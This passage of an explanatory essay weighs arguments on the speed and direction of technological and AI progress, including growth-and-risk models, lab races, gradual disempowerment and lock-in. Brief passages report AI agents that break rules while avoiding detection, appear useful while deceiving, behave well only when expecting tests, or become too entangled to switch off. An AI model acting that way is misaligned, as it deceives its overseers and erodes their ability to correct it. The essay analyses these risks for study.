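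Ord does not conclude that progress is bad. Historians have shown that it has made lives much better, but we cannot tell from this whether it has also shortened humanity's future. In the worked example, an advancement gains about $10p - 1$ on average, where $p$ is the chance that the end date is fixed, so it is worthwhile if that chance is above roughly 10%. If the final years were 1,000 times as good as the present ones, a chance of 0.1% would be enough. Ord finds this defence of progress promising.

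Protection from natural disasters is a weaker defence of progress. Humanity has already survived about 2,000 centuries, and the fossil record suggests that natural extinction risk is below one in 1,000 per century. Progress can therefore remove little natural extinction risk, and it appears to have added larger risks.

The loss of 1 unit in the example also assumes that the skipped year is free of danger. If each year at today's level of technology carries a 0.1% risk of extinction, skipping one saves about 0.1% of 9,550, or 9.5 units. That more than makes up for the 1 unit lost, even if every later danger also comes sooner. Whether speed is good then depends on whether people can skip that risk.

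### How faster growth could make people safer

The economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner built a model in which they can. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with the hazard rate $\delta$, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time. The chance of surviving forever, leaving natural disasters aside, is

$$S_\infty = e^{-X}, \qquad X = \int_0^\infty \delta\,dt = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

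where $A$ is the level of technology, $\dot A$ is how fast it rises, and $X$ is cumulative risk. The second integral adds up risk by level of technology instead of by date. It applies when danger comes from being at a certain level, as it does when countries keep large nuclear arsenals. This is called state risk. Because $\dot A$ is in the denominator, moving through a dangerous level twice as fast halves the risk there.

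If technology never becomes safe enough, $X$ is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. If it does become safe enough, going faster raises the chance of survival. Stopping is fatal in this model because the yearly danger then never goes away. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. Yearly risk might fall, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if such shocks kept recurring, they would presumably end in disaster.

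The model so far gives no reason to expect that technology will become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find a reason in rising wealth. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a sensible government gives up more consumption for safety. Risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. But this requires the value of extra consumption to fall quickly enough. Economists measure how quickly it falls with a number, $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and at $\gamma = 2$, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. In the main version of the model, people have a chance of surviving forever only if $\gamma$ is above 1.

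With $\gamma$ at 1.5 and a yearly risk of 0.1% today, Trammell and Aschenbrenner get a 65% chance of survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, which is a modest gain for a decade of progress but a large one to anyone who values a very long future.

### Danger from inventing things

The result can change if danger comes from inventing technologies instead of having them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and represent it by making the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress:

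$$\delta = \bar\delta A^{\alpha} \dot A^{\,\zeta}$$

Here $\bar\delta$ and $\alpha$ set how dangerous each level of technology is to reach. Doubling the speed of progress multiplies yearly risk by $2^{\zeta}$ but halves the length of the period, so total risk changes by a factor of $2^{\zeta-1}$. At $\zeta = 1$, the risk from each invention doesn't depend on how quickly it arrives, so speed doesn't change the total. At $\zeta = 2$, doubling the speed doubles the total risk, while at $\zeta = 0.5$ it cuts the total by about 29%. Whenever $\zeta$ is above zero, halting progress altogether is safest.

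Some of the danger from AI looks like transition risk, since the main fear is that someone will build a system nobody can control. Faster development would make $\zeta$ larger than 1 if the same few safety researchers had to check more new systems at once. It could make $\zeta$ smaller if one safety measure protected against several dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that good policy widens the range in which speed helps, but this result depends partly on their assumption that safety measures can be shared across dangers. They consider the overall effect of speed on transition risk ambiguous.

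Their more optimistic results also assume that governments respond well and that safety keeps up with technology. They give a counterexample in which protective measures improve on a fixed timetable, so that the hazard rate is $A_t/(1+t)^2$, where $A_t$ is the level of technology. If technology grows like $(1+t)^{0.5}$, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows like $(1+t)^{1.5}$, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. AI progress may be closer to this counterexample than to one where everything speeds up equally, since AI has sped up most in programming and mathematics, and laws and institutions have not obviously sped up.

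Readers had doubts about the role of wealth as early as 2019, when Aschenbrenner posted a draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. One commenter argued that fear of being conquered can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. If so, wealth alone won't bring risk down. Another reader agreed, and thought such a simple model probably shouldn't change anyone's beliefs much.

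The newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) states the claim more carefully. It finds that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer, but above it they have to choose between wealth and safety. This result does not show whether AI is already moving faster than the safest rate.

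### People alive now

Bostrom's argument for patience is weaker for anyone who cares mainly about people who already exist. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts short existing people's lives, by about 40 years each on Bostrom's figures, and the trillions who would never be born don't count as victims. If advanced technology could greatly extend lives, speed would become urgent, because people who die before it arrives would not benefit from it. Bostrom concluded that someone with this view has to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

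As a rough calculation, suppose AI would end ageing, and 1% of people die each year until it arrives. A year's delay would deprive 1% of the population of that benefit, while extinction would deprive everyone of it. Waiting a year is then worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by about one percentage point. Bostrom's other argument would justify waiting 10 million years for the same reduction. The case for speed is weaker if AI is unlikely to extend lives much, since extinction would still take away the decades people already expect.

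### Jones's gamble

Charles Jones, the economist behind the growth model that others have applied to AI research, asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simpler model in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Society can stop using it at any time and keep the gains. It should continue as long as

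$$\delta \times v(c) \le g$$

where $g$ is the growth rate, $\delta$ is the yearly risk and $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts $v(c)$ at 6 for the United States, since Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000. With $g/\delta = 10$, people should keep using AI until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

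| How quickly extra consumption loses value | Years of AI use | Consumption rises to | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 1$ | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| $\gamma = 2$ | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| $\gamma = 3$ | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, $g/\delta$ falls to 5, below the current value of life, and people should stop at once in all three cases. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". A one-point difference in risk that nobody knows how to measure can change the recommendation from 40 years of use to none.

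In a second model, society takes a single gamble at the start and either goes extinct or enjoys the benefits from then on. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| If people survive, AI brings | $\gamma \approx 1$ | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
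| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When $\gamma$ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies little risk of extinction. On Jones's scale, a person's wellbeing is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so unlimited consumption adds only a sixth. A one-in-seven chance of extinction would cancel that gain. Because ordinary growth would have delivered part of the gain anyway, the highest risk worth taking falls to one in fourteen.

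Longer lives matter much more. Jones assumes that a successful AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The model discounts the future partly because people die, so the lower death rate also reduces its effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%. The future is then worth a third more, which by itself justifies a 25% risk.

Greater concern for the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does, much as Bostrom would expect. If AI also halves the death rate, Jones finds that risks of up to about 90% become acceptable. The figure is so high because lower mortality cuts an already small discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes the future count for 11 times as much. Longer lives also make the population grow faster forever in this version. In a simpler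 version with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

Neither model establishes how fast AI should arrive. Jones leaves out the option of delaying AI until safety research makes it less dangerous. Such a delay would give up a few years of benefits instead of all of them. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of a pause, and in the corrected code from August 2025, pausing is the best choice under some assumptions.

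### How much safety a year's delay must buy

To make the arguments easier to compare, the table shows for each one the cut in extinction risk that would make up for the benefits lost in one year of delay.

| Assumptions | Cut in risk needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Future of a billion years, all lives count (Bostrom) | 0.0000001 |
| Future of a million years, high and steady value (Ord) | 0.0001 |
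| The 1,000-year example, end fixed | 0.1 |
| The 1,000-year example, end moves | None, since delay adds value |
| Only people alive now count, AI ends ageing | About 1 |

These figures leave out any risk that delay itself adds. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a year of delay lowers the chance of survival by about 0.07 percentage points. For someone who cares mainly about people alive now, that adds little to the lost benefits, which are equivalent to 1 percentage point. For someone who values a future of a million years, the added risk is hundreds of times larger than the lost benefits, so the value of delay depends almost entirely on whether it makes extinction more or less likely.

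## Arguments that unsteered progress carries long-run risks

A delay could make catastrophe more or less likely, depending on the cause of the catastrophe. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have described several ways unsteered technology could end badly. Most don't require progress to accelerate. If the same machines arrived over two centuries, companies would still race each other to build them, and the machines would still replace workers. Faster progress makes these problems worse mainly by leaving people less time to respond.

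### Races that nobody wants

Competition can produce results that every competitor dislikes. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* collects examples, such as countries that arm because their neighbours do and fish farmers who pollute the lake they share. In each case a competitor can gain an edge by sacrificing something of value, but the edge disappears once the others do the same, and all of them are left without what they sacrificed.

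AI companies could fall into this trap over safety. Suppose two of them each choose between testing carefully and rushing. The table shows invented payoffs, with the first company's listed before its rival's.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| First company is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First company rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Rushing earns the first company 4 instead of 3 if its rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival rushes. The rival faces the same choice, so both rush and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. This result depends on three premises: being careful slows a company down, a company gains more from a lead than it loses by being less careful, and neither company can trust the other's promise to slow down.

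The trap weakens if the companies expect to compete again, because each can threaten to rush in every later round if the other rushes once. A company that rushes first then gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. With these payoffs, the threat deters rushing if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. But a race to automate AI research may have no later round if the winner's lead becomes too large to catch.

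*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, argues that people can escape many traps if they are 95% selfish instead of 100%. One way to test this is to let each company count 5% of its rival's payoff as its own. With the payoffs above, the weight would have to exceed a third to keep two careful companies from rushing. If rushing against a careful rival had a payoff of only 3.1, a 5% weight would be enough, because staying careful would be worth 3.15 and rushing 3.1. But two companies that were already rushing would continue, because being careful alone would still be worth far less than rushing.

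In the July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Carlsmith treats races of this kind as the easier problem, because everyone in them would welcome a way out and better technology might make promises easier to monitor and enforce.

### Values that lose

Coordinating to limit competition is much harder if the winners like the result. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a possible future in which competition gradually eliminates the things that make life worth living, because beings who do without them get more done. Leisure and art might disappear first, and even consciousness might disappear if unconscious machines worked more efficiently.

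The usual reply is what Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that someone who cares about beauty can compete just as ruthlessly as someone who doesn't, then use the resources they gain to pursue beauty later. On this view, good values are no lasting disadvantage as long as the people who hold them are patient and have equally capable AI.

Carlsmith's counterexample is a "locust" that wants only to spread and consume as fast as possible. It might burn an entire galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next one. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy couldn't copy that strategy without destroying what they were competing for. They couldn't bargain with the locust either, because it wants only to keep going.

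The damage depends on where the two sides start, how fast they travel, and whether the slower side can hold what it has already settled. If both start from the same place, the one that travels 1% faster reaches every distant galaxy first, but if they start from opposite sides, they meet almost exactly in the middle. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, and estimated that unrestrained locusts would reduce the future's value by about 20%. These are guesses about very remote events, but a fifth of the future's value is a large loss. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require some limits on competition, despite the risks of imposing them.

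### Selection among AI systems

A nearer version of the argument concerns which AI systems people adopt. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reasons as follows:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens safety measures.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

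"Selfish" here describes behaviour that helps a system spread while harming people, whether or not the system intends anything. Selection requires only that systems vary, that new versions resemble old ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions because companies adapt them to different jobs, build new versions from old ones, and copy the ones that work best.

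Hendrycks compares two business agents, one with the rule "don't break the law" and the other with "don't get caught breaking the law". The second has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. Even a small advantage adds up. If agents with the second rule start at 1% of the total and spread 10% faster than the others in each generation, they make up half after 48 generations and 99% after 97.

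The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites to show that selection doesn't depend on biology, also shows how people could prevent this. Let $z$ be how ruthless an agent is and $w$ how many successors it leaves. The average ruthlessness of the next generation changes by

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

The first term is selection, which is positive if ruthless agents leave more successors. Customers can make it negative by refusing to buy ruthless agents. The second term is the change between an agent and its successor, which developers can make negative by training each new version to be less ruthless.

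In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich make this reply by analogy with domestication. Wolves evolved without anyone's guidance, but people bred dogs to be friendly. The more foresighted people choose which systems survive, the less the process resembles evolution in the wild, even in a ruthless market. Boudry nevertheless takes selection more seriously than the common argument that any intelligent system will seek self-preservation as a means to its goals. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) calls selection "a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures".

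Domestication works well on traits the breeder can see, such as aggression in bulls, but a company may not notice which of its AI agents mislead it. Hendrycks points out that an agent that only appears useful will also spread, and that training rewards models for saying what people believe is true, even when people are wrong. Selection by customers could therefore make AI systems both more pleasant and more deceptive.

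As evidence that competition already erodes safety, Hendrycks compares IBM's chess program Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, with modern systems that learn for themselves and whose reasoning is obscure. Developers did give up transparency for performance. But this supports only the first premise, because being harder to understand than Deep Blue doesn't make modern systems more selfish.

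### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their future even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work.
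2. AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for almost all of that work.
3. Companies and governments that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't.
4. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to make them.
5. The loss of influence in one area spreads to the others.
6. People end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

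Workers have received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so people do most of the work and buy most of what is produced. If AI does the work, the AI's owners receive the income. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while the workers' share falls from 60% to 10%. Total wages rise from 60 to 100, so workers are richer but have much less say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If the share falls to 3%, wages drop to 30, and workers may also have to outbid AI companies for land and energy. Early wage growth could be misleading, because in one model Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before automation is complete.

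Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect revenue from AI to have a similar effect. AI could also replace the police and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, removing the threat of revolt that restrains even dictators.

Culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. An ideology that AI systems can spread among themselves wouldn't need healthy human followers to survive. A small precedent is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. News stories and social media posts about it ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other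 companies.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy institution to rescue a failing one would shift the problem to the healthy one. If governments taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend entirely on the state when the state no longer depended on them.

Carlsmith accepts that human labour will eventually be uncompetitive but distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a guard for their children don't do the guarding, but the guard's work still serves their values. Similarly, people who owned capable and obedient AI could keep their influence without working. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owners could supervise AI labour that was too fast and complex for them to follow. Even if they could, most people own little, so ownership would preserve the influence of humanity in general better than that of the average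 worker.

The fourth step is the weakest. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies treat them well because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. These cases suggest that good institutions can outlast the need for people's labour. However, pensioners live among workers who share their interests, human officials and soldiers run the Norwegian state, and nobody has seen a state that needed no people.

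*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress. The objection matters if progress stops before AI can replace most workers, because people would then keep their bargaining power. A pause followed by further progress would only postpone the problem. The process has barely begun, since few firms use AI heavily. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking it through measures such as labour's share of GDP and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, which would at least let people check the argument as events unfold.

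### Dangerous discoveries

Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. According to the forum post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, which quotes his paper, the hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, another summary, sets the threshold for devastation at the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade.

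The world is semi-anarchic in Bostrom's sense because police can't reliably stop individuals from doing forbidden things, no authority can make countries cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. In one of his thought experiments, anyone can make a nuclear weapon from common materials. If only one person in ten million wanted to use one, that would still be 800 people. Other technologies could be catastrophic without malicious individuals. A weapon might give an advantage to whichever country struck first, or billions of people might use a cheap, useful product that does a little harm with each use.

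The argument depends on the urn containing a black ball. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving the world towards such cases and warns about the downsides of relying on governance. A global authority strong enough to watch everyone could become a tyranny that no outside power could remove. That would also be a permanent catastrophe, so such an authority is justified only if black balls are likely enough.

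Our survival so far is poor evidence either way about whether future inventions will be safe. Suppose people have made 1,000 major inventions and none has ended civilization. At the usual 95% confidence level, this shows only that the chance per invention is below about 0.3%. If the chance were 0.3%, there would still be about a 95% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 would end civilization. The record is also skewed, because nobody would be here to count an earlier invention that had done so.

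The pace of invention affects whether protections such as vaccines, better locks and ways of detecting weapons are invented in time to guard against technologies that could devastate civilization. It doesn't change how many such technologies are possible.

### Less time to respond

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. The new technologies would raise questions about weapons, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of space. If people and institutions keep deliberating at their old pace, they will decide many of these questions badly or not at all.

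If technology advanced at ten times its usual speed, a four-year term of government would contain 40 years' worth of technological change. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, and countries agreed to limit them in 1987. A response that took the same 13 years would come after 130 years' worth of technological change.

AI could speed up the response too. It can draft laws, predict the effects of a policy and search for compromises much faster than officials can. But elections follow a calendar, courts have to hear both sides, and voters need time to form opinions about something new. The argument therefore depends on technology speeding up more than decision-making does, which seems likely if AI improves fastest on tasks whose answers computers can check.

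The tenfold figure is a scenario, and nothing so far comes close to it. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast, but that estimate covers one company's software, and much other technology still has to wait for factories, clinical trials and customers. Still, some decisions about AI could become urgent years before any such explosion, because a company can automate its own research without waiting for the rest of the economy.

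### Research by AI with unknown aims

Automated research could also remove people from AI development. Hendrycks argues that if AI systems develop their successors, people will have less influence over how those successors behave, and each generation may drift further from what the original designers intended. This worry is based on two premises: developers can test a system's behavior but can't directly verify its aims, and a system can pass its flaws to its successor through the code, data and tests it creates. If each generation had a 1% chance of introducing a harmful aim that nobody noticed, the chance of at least one such change in 50 generations would be about 39%.

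A company can use an AI's result without trusting the AI if it can check the result. When an AI proposes a faster training method, researchers can run it and time it, but that doesn't tell them whether the resulting model is honest. A model that behaves well because it shares its developers' aims could score the same as one that behaves well because it expects to be tested.

The evidence gives some reassurance about current models but little about later ones. People still led most kinds of research tasks at Anthropic in August, which gave them many chances to intervene, and METR judged the risk from the July models to be low. But Claude's code reviews missed most of the bugs in Anthropic's test, and a flaw that a system hid deliberately would presumably be harder to catch.

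### From "unpredictable" to "bad"

Even if people lose control of the future to competition or automation, that alone doesn't mean the future will be bad. Nobody planned the English language, for example, and most of the people who use it are content with it. An argument that an unsteered future will be bad needs a further premise, either that few possible futures are good or that mistakes become permanent.

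*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), part of the series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), defends the first premise. It argues that even a rich and peaceful future could fall far short of the best one possible, which it calls eutopia. A summary of the essay, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025), compares humanity to a ship looking for an uninhabited island. The ship is more likely to arrive if the island is large and close, or if the crew navigates well.

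One reason to think that few possible futures come close to the best one is that the value of a future may be a product of many factors instead of a sum. Suppose ten things matter, such as freedom, the treatment of animals and digital minds, and how people use space, and a civilization achieves 90% of what is possible on each. If the scores add, it achieves 90% of the best future. If they multiply, it achieves 35% ($0.9^{10}$), and a zero on any one of them makes the whole future worthless. People in the past accepted slavery without seeing it as a catastrophe, so a future society could also score close to zero on something without noticing.

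The idea that a future's value is a product of several factors, so that one failure cancels everything else, is an ethical claim that many people would reject. A future can also fall short of the best without being bad. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best one needn't be barren, since today's world without its suffering might be worth no more than that. Many more futures would satisfy someone who mainly wants their descendants to live well than someone who wants the best possible universe.

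If few possible futures are good, reaching one is also hard for people who are trying to. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that, as a moral philosopher, he had "no clue what that good society looks like" once people share the world with trillions of AI beings. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) considers whether a minority who care about doing good could reach a good future by trading with people who want other things. The main weakness of this approach is that ruthless groups could threaten to create something terrible unless others met their demands.

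### Mistakes that become permanent

The premise about permanence, usually called lock-in, doesn't require good futures to be rare. Suppose a society has a 1% chance each year of making a serious mistake, and a 10% chance each year of correcting a mistake it has made. Over the long run, it spends about 9% of its time living with mistakes. Now suppose one mistake in twenty is permanent. The society's chance of getting stuck with one is then over a third within 1,000 years and about 99% within 10,000. In Ord's framework, getting stuck would lower the value of every later year.

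AI could make lock-in easier. Dictators die, and their successors often change course, but a ruler could leave instructions to AI systems that don't age and can copy themselves exactly. A government with automated police wouldn't have to fear revolt. Hendrycks adds that lock-in could also happen without a ruler, if AI systems become so entangled with power grids, finance and people's private lives that switching them off would do too much damage.

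Good arrangements can become permanent too. If a society is twice as likely to lock in good institutions as bad ones, its chance of ending up with bad ones is only about one in three. So the possibility of lock-in makes early choices matter more, but it isn't evidence that unsteered choices will be bad. They are likely to be bad only if the process favours bad outcomes, as it would if ruthless competitors usually won or if institutions no longer needed people.

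### Correcting course without a plan

Societies already fix many mistakes without an overall plan. Customers leave a company that sells dangerous products, its victims sue, and voters replace a government that ignores them. These people only need to know that something has gone wrong, not where technology is heading. This is a strong reply to the claim that progress needs a single destination, and this way of correcting mistakes works even when experts are wrong about the future.

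Self-correction works best when the harm is visible, slow and reversible. A court can compensate the victims of a faulty car, but it can't do much after a pandemic that kills most people. Self-correction also depends on customers having money, judges being able to understand the case and governments needing voters. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons to expect AI to weaken all three conditions, so anyone who relies on self-correction to address AI's harms has to show that it would still work as those conditions weaken.

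The historical record supports some optimism, since technology has made most people healthier and richer over the past two centuries, mostly without anyone choosing its overall direction. But throughout, economies needed workers and armies needed soldiers, which gave the powerful a reason to keep people fed, educated and fairly content. If that need explains much of the benefit, the record doesn't carry over to a world that no longer needs workers and soldiers, though it carries over much better if most of the benefit came from people's goodwill or from political ideas.

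### Hanson's defence of drift

In *Earth a status report*, a reply to Alexander, the economist Robin Hanson denies that competition destroys what matters. Competition has shaped life for four billion years, and Hanson judges that the lives of creatures with brains have been worth living on average. He also argues that competition has been the only robust remedy for organisations that decay from within. A single world government or an all-powerful AI would have no competitors to replace it if it decayed, and might stop people from settling distant places that it couldn't control.

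Hanson also accepts that descendants will have different values, as they always have. He doesn't think it would be a great tragedy if they communicated mostly by text and lost interest in music, and certainly not a reason to risk everything on a system that freezes today's preferences. Most people would probably agree about music. They find many of their ancestors' values repugnant, and would expect their own descendants to improve on theirs.

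Hanson and Carlsmith disagree more sharply about where the drift leads. Hanson predicts that if competition continues, descendants will eventually value reproduction directly, after which their values need never change again. Such descendants would be close to Carlsmith's locusts, which value growth for its own sake. Hanson considers modest drift good enough, while Carlsmith fears losing beauty, compassion and perhaps consciousness. Evidence about competition can't settle the disagreement, because it is partly about what is worth keeping.

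The speed and source of the drift also matter. Human values have changed over generations, and parents raised the children who later disagreed with them. If AI systems came to run most of the world, their values would depend on training and selection and could change with every new version. An AI civilization that felt nothing would be a much greater break with the past than one that had lost interest in music.

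Hanson recommends innovation through small trials instead of a grand plan, so that people can copy what works and abandon what doesn't. A city can test a basic income or an AI judge this way and go back if it dislikes the result. But nobody can run a small trial of an AI system that might escape control, or of a weapon that anyone could make once the method was public.

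## Whether a technology's direction can be chosen

If a technology is too dangerous to test on a small scale, people have to choose its course before they see the results. Several writers doubt that anyone can, because someone else will build whatever is useful. History largely supports them on which inventions eventually appear, but much less on when, in what order and for what purpose.

### Inventions that somebody will make anyway

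One reason to doubt that a technology's direction can be chosen is the technological completion conjecture, which Nick Bostrom set out in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture doesn't specify when they will gain each capability or how they will use it. A civilization could develop broad-spectrum vaccines before or after anyone can engineer a virus, and either order would fit the conjecture, but a civilization that developed the vaccines afterwards might not survive to gain the remaining capabilities.

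The founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI that can do people's jobs, make the bolder claim that AI that fully replaces workers is bound to come. In *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil compare civilization to a stream running down a valley, whereas most people imagine it as a ship with a captain. They point out that inventors often make the same discovery independently, and that societies with no contact each developed cities and writing. They argue that full replacement will come because such AI will be far more useful than AI that only assists workers. In their view, the remaining choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

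Independent discovery is good evidence that one inventor's refusal changes little. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so the world would have had telephones without Bell. But a law that bound both men might have delayed the telephone for as long as the law was in force. The evidence is also biased, because a list of inventions leaves out what people could have built but didn't.

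In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that military and economic competition pushes societies towards whatever technology makes them stronger, because rivals conquer, outcompete or convert the ones that hold out. Japan's rulers kept firearms few and old-fashioned for about two centuries. After American warships forced the country to open its ports in the 1850s, Japan built a modern army within a generation.

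Dafoe also argues that much of the disagreement over determinism comes from looking at different scales. Historians who study one invention closely find people making real choices, while those who compare whole centuries find societies converging. Countries still differ over mains voltage and which side of the road to drive on, but they all have electricity and cars. If competition removes the choice, the freedom left depends on how large an advantage the technology gives and how soon a rival could exploit it. Frontier AI may give a very large advantage, and the closest rivals are months behind, so its direction would be hard to choose.

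### Doubts about whoever does the steering

Accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, think central steering would do more harm than open competition even if it worked. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, so no central body can collect it. Andreessen adds that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

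Germany's decision to close its nuclear power stations is decent evidence for this view. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that burning more fossil fuel instead caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The pollution was a larger danger than the nuclear risk the government was trying to avoid, but a less dramatic one.

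But coal also competed in that market, and its owners didn't pay for the deaths it caused. Hayek's argument works best when prices reflect the costs of a decision, but a company that risks a catastrophe can lose at most everything it owns. The accelerationist case is therefore strong against officials picking the best use of AI in schools or hospitals, but much weaker against a rule requiring developers to test for dangers that would fall mainly on other people.

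### Acting before the effects are known

A government that wants to steer a technology has to decide when to act. David Collingridge described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows which changes it needs. Once the harm is obvious, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

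American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923. By the time the government started phasing it out in the 1970s, refineries and most of the country's cars depended on it, and the full ban for road vehicles came only in 1996. Ignorance only partly explains the delay, because public health experts had warned of lead poisoning at a federal conference in 1925, when stopping would have been cheap. They foresaw the harm but couldn't prove its size and had no power over the companies.

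Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to reverse instead of trying to predict well. For AI, this favours licences that expire, hardware that someone can switch off, and systems that people can still replace after a few years. This approach offers little protection against a mistake that is irreversible from the start, such as publishing the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of a system that turns out to be able to design weapons.

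### Changing what pays

Governments can influence direction without forbidding anything, because inventors go where the money is. Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2012) built a model of this in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*. Inventors choose between clean and dirty energy. Leaving out constants, the profit from a clean invention relative to a dirty one is

$$\frac{\Pi_c}{\Pi_d} = \left(\frac{A_c}{A_d}\right)^{(1-\alpha)(\varepsilon-1)}$$

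where $A_c$ and $A_d$ are how advanced each technology is, $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to machines, and $\varepsilon$ measures how easily one kind of energy replaces the other. If they are good substitutes ($\varepsilon > 1$), the exponent is positive and inventors prefer the technology that is already ahead. The market then keeps widening a lead that may have begun by accident.

Suppose $\alpha$ is one third and $\varepsilon$ is 3, so the exponent is 4/3, and dirty technology is twice as advanced as clean technology. A clean invention then earns only 40% as much as a dirty one, and every inventor works on dirty energy. A subsidy that multiplies the reward for clean inventions by just over 2.5 would move them all to clean energy. If whichever technology they work on improves by 7% a year, clean energy catches up in about ten years, and after that inventors keep working on it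 without a subsidy. The table shows the effect of starting later.

| Subsidy starts | Lead of dirty technology | Increase in reward needed | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2x | 2.5x | 10 |
| In 10 years | 3.9x | 6.2x | 20 |
| In 20 years | 7.7x | 15x | 30 |

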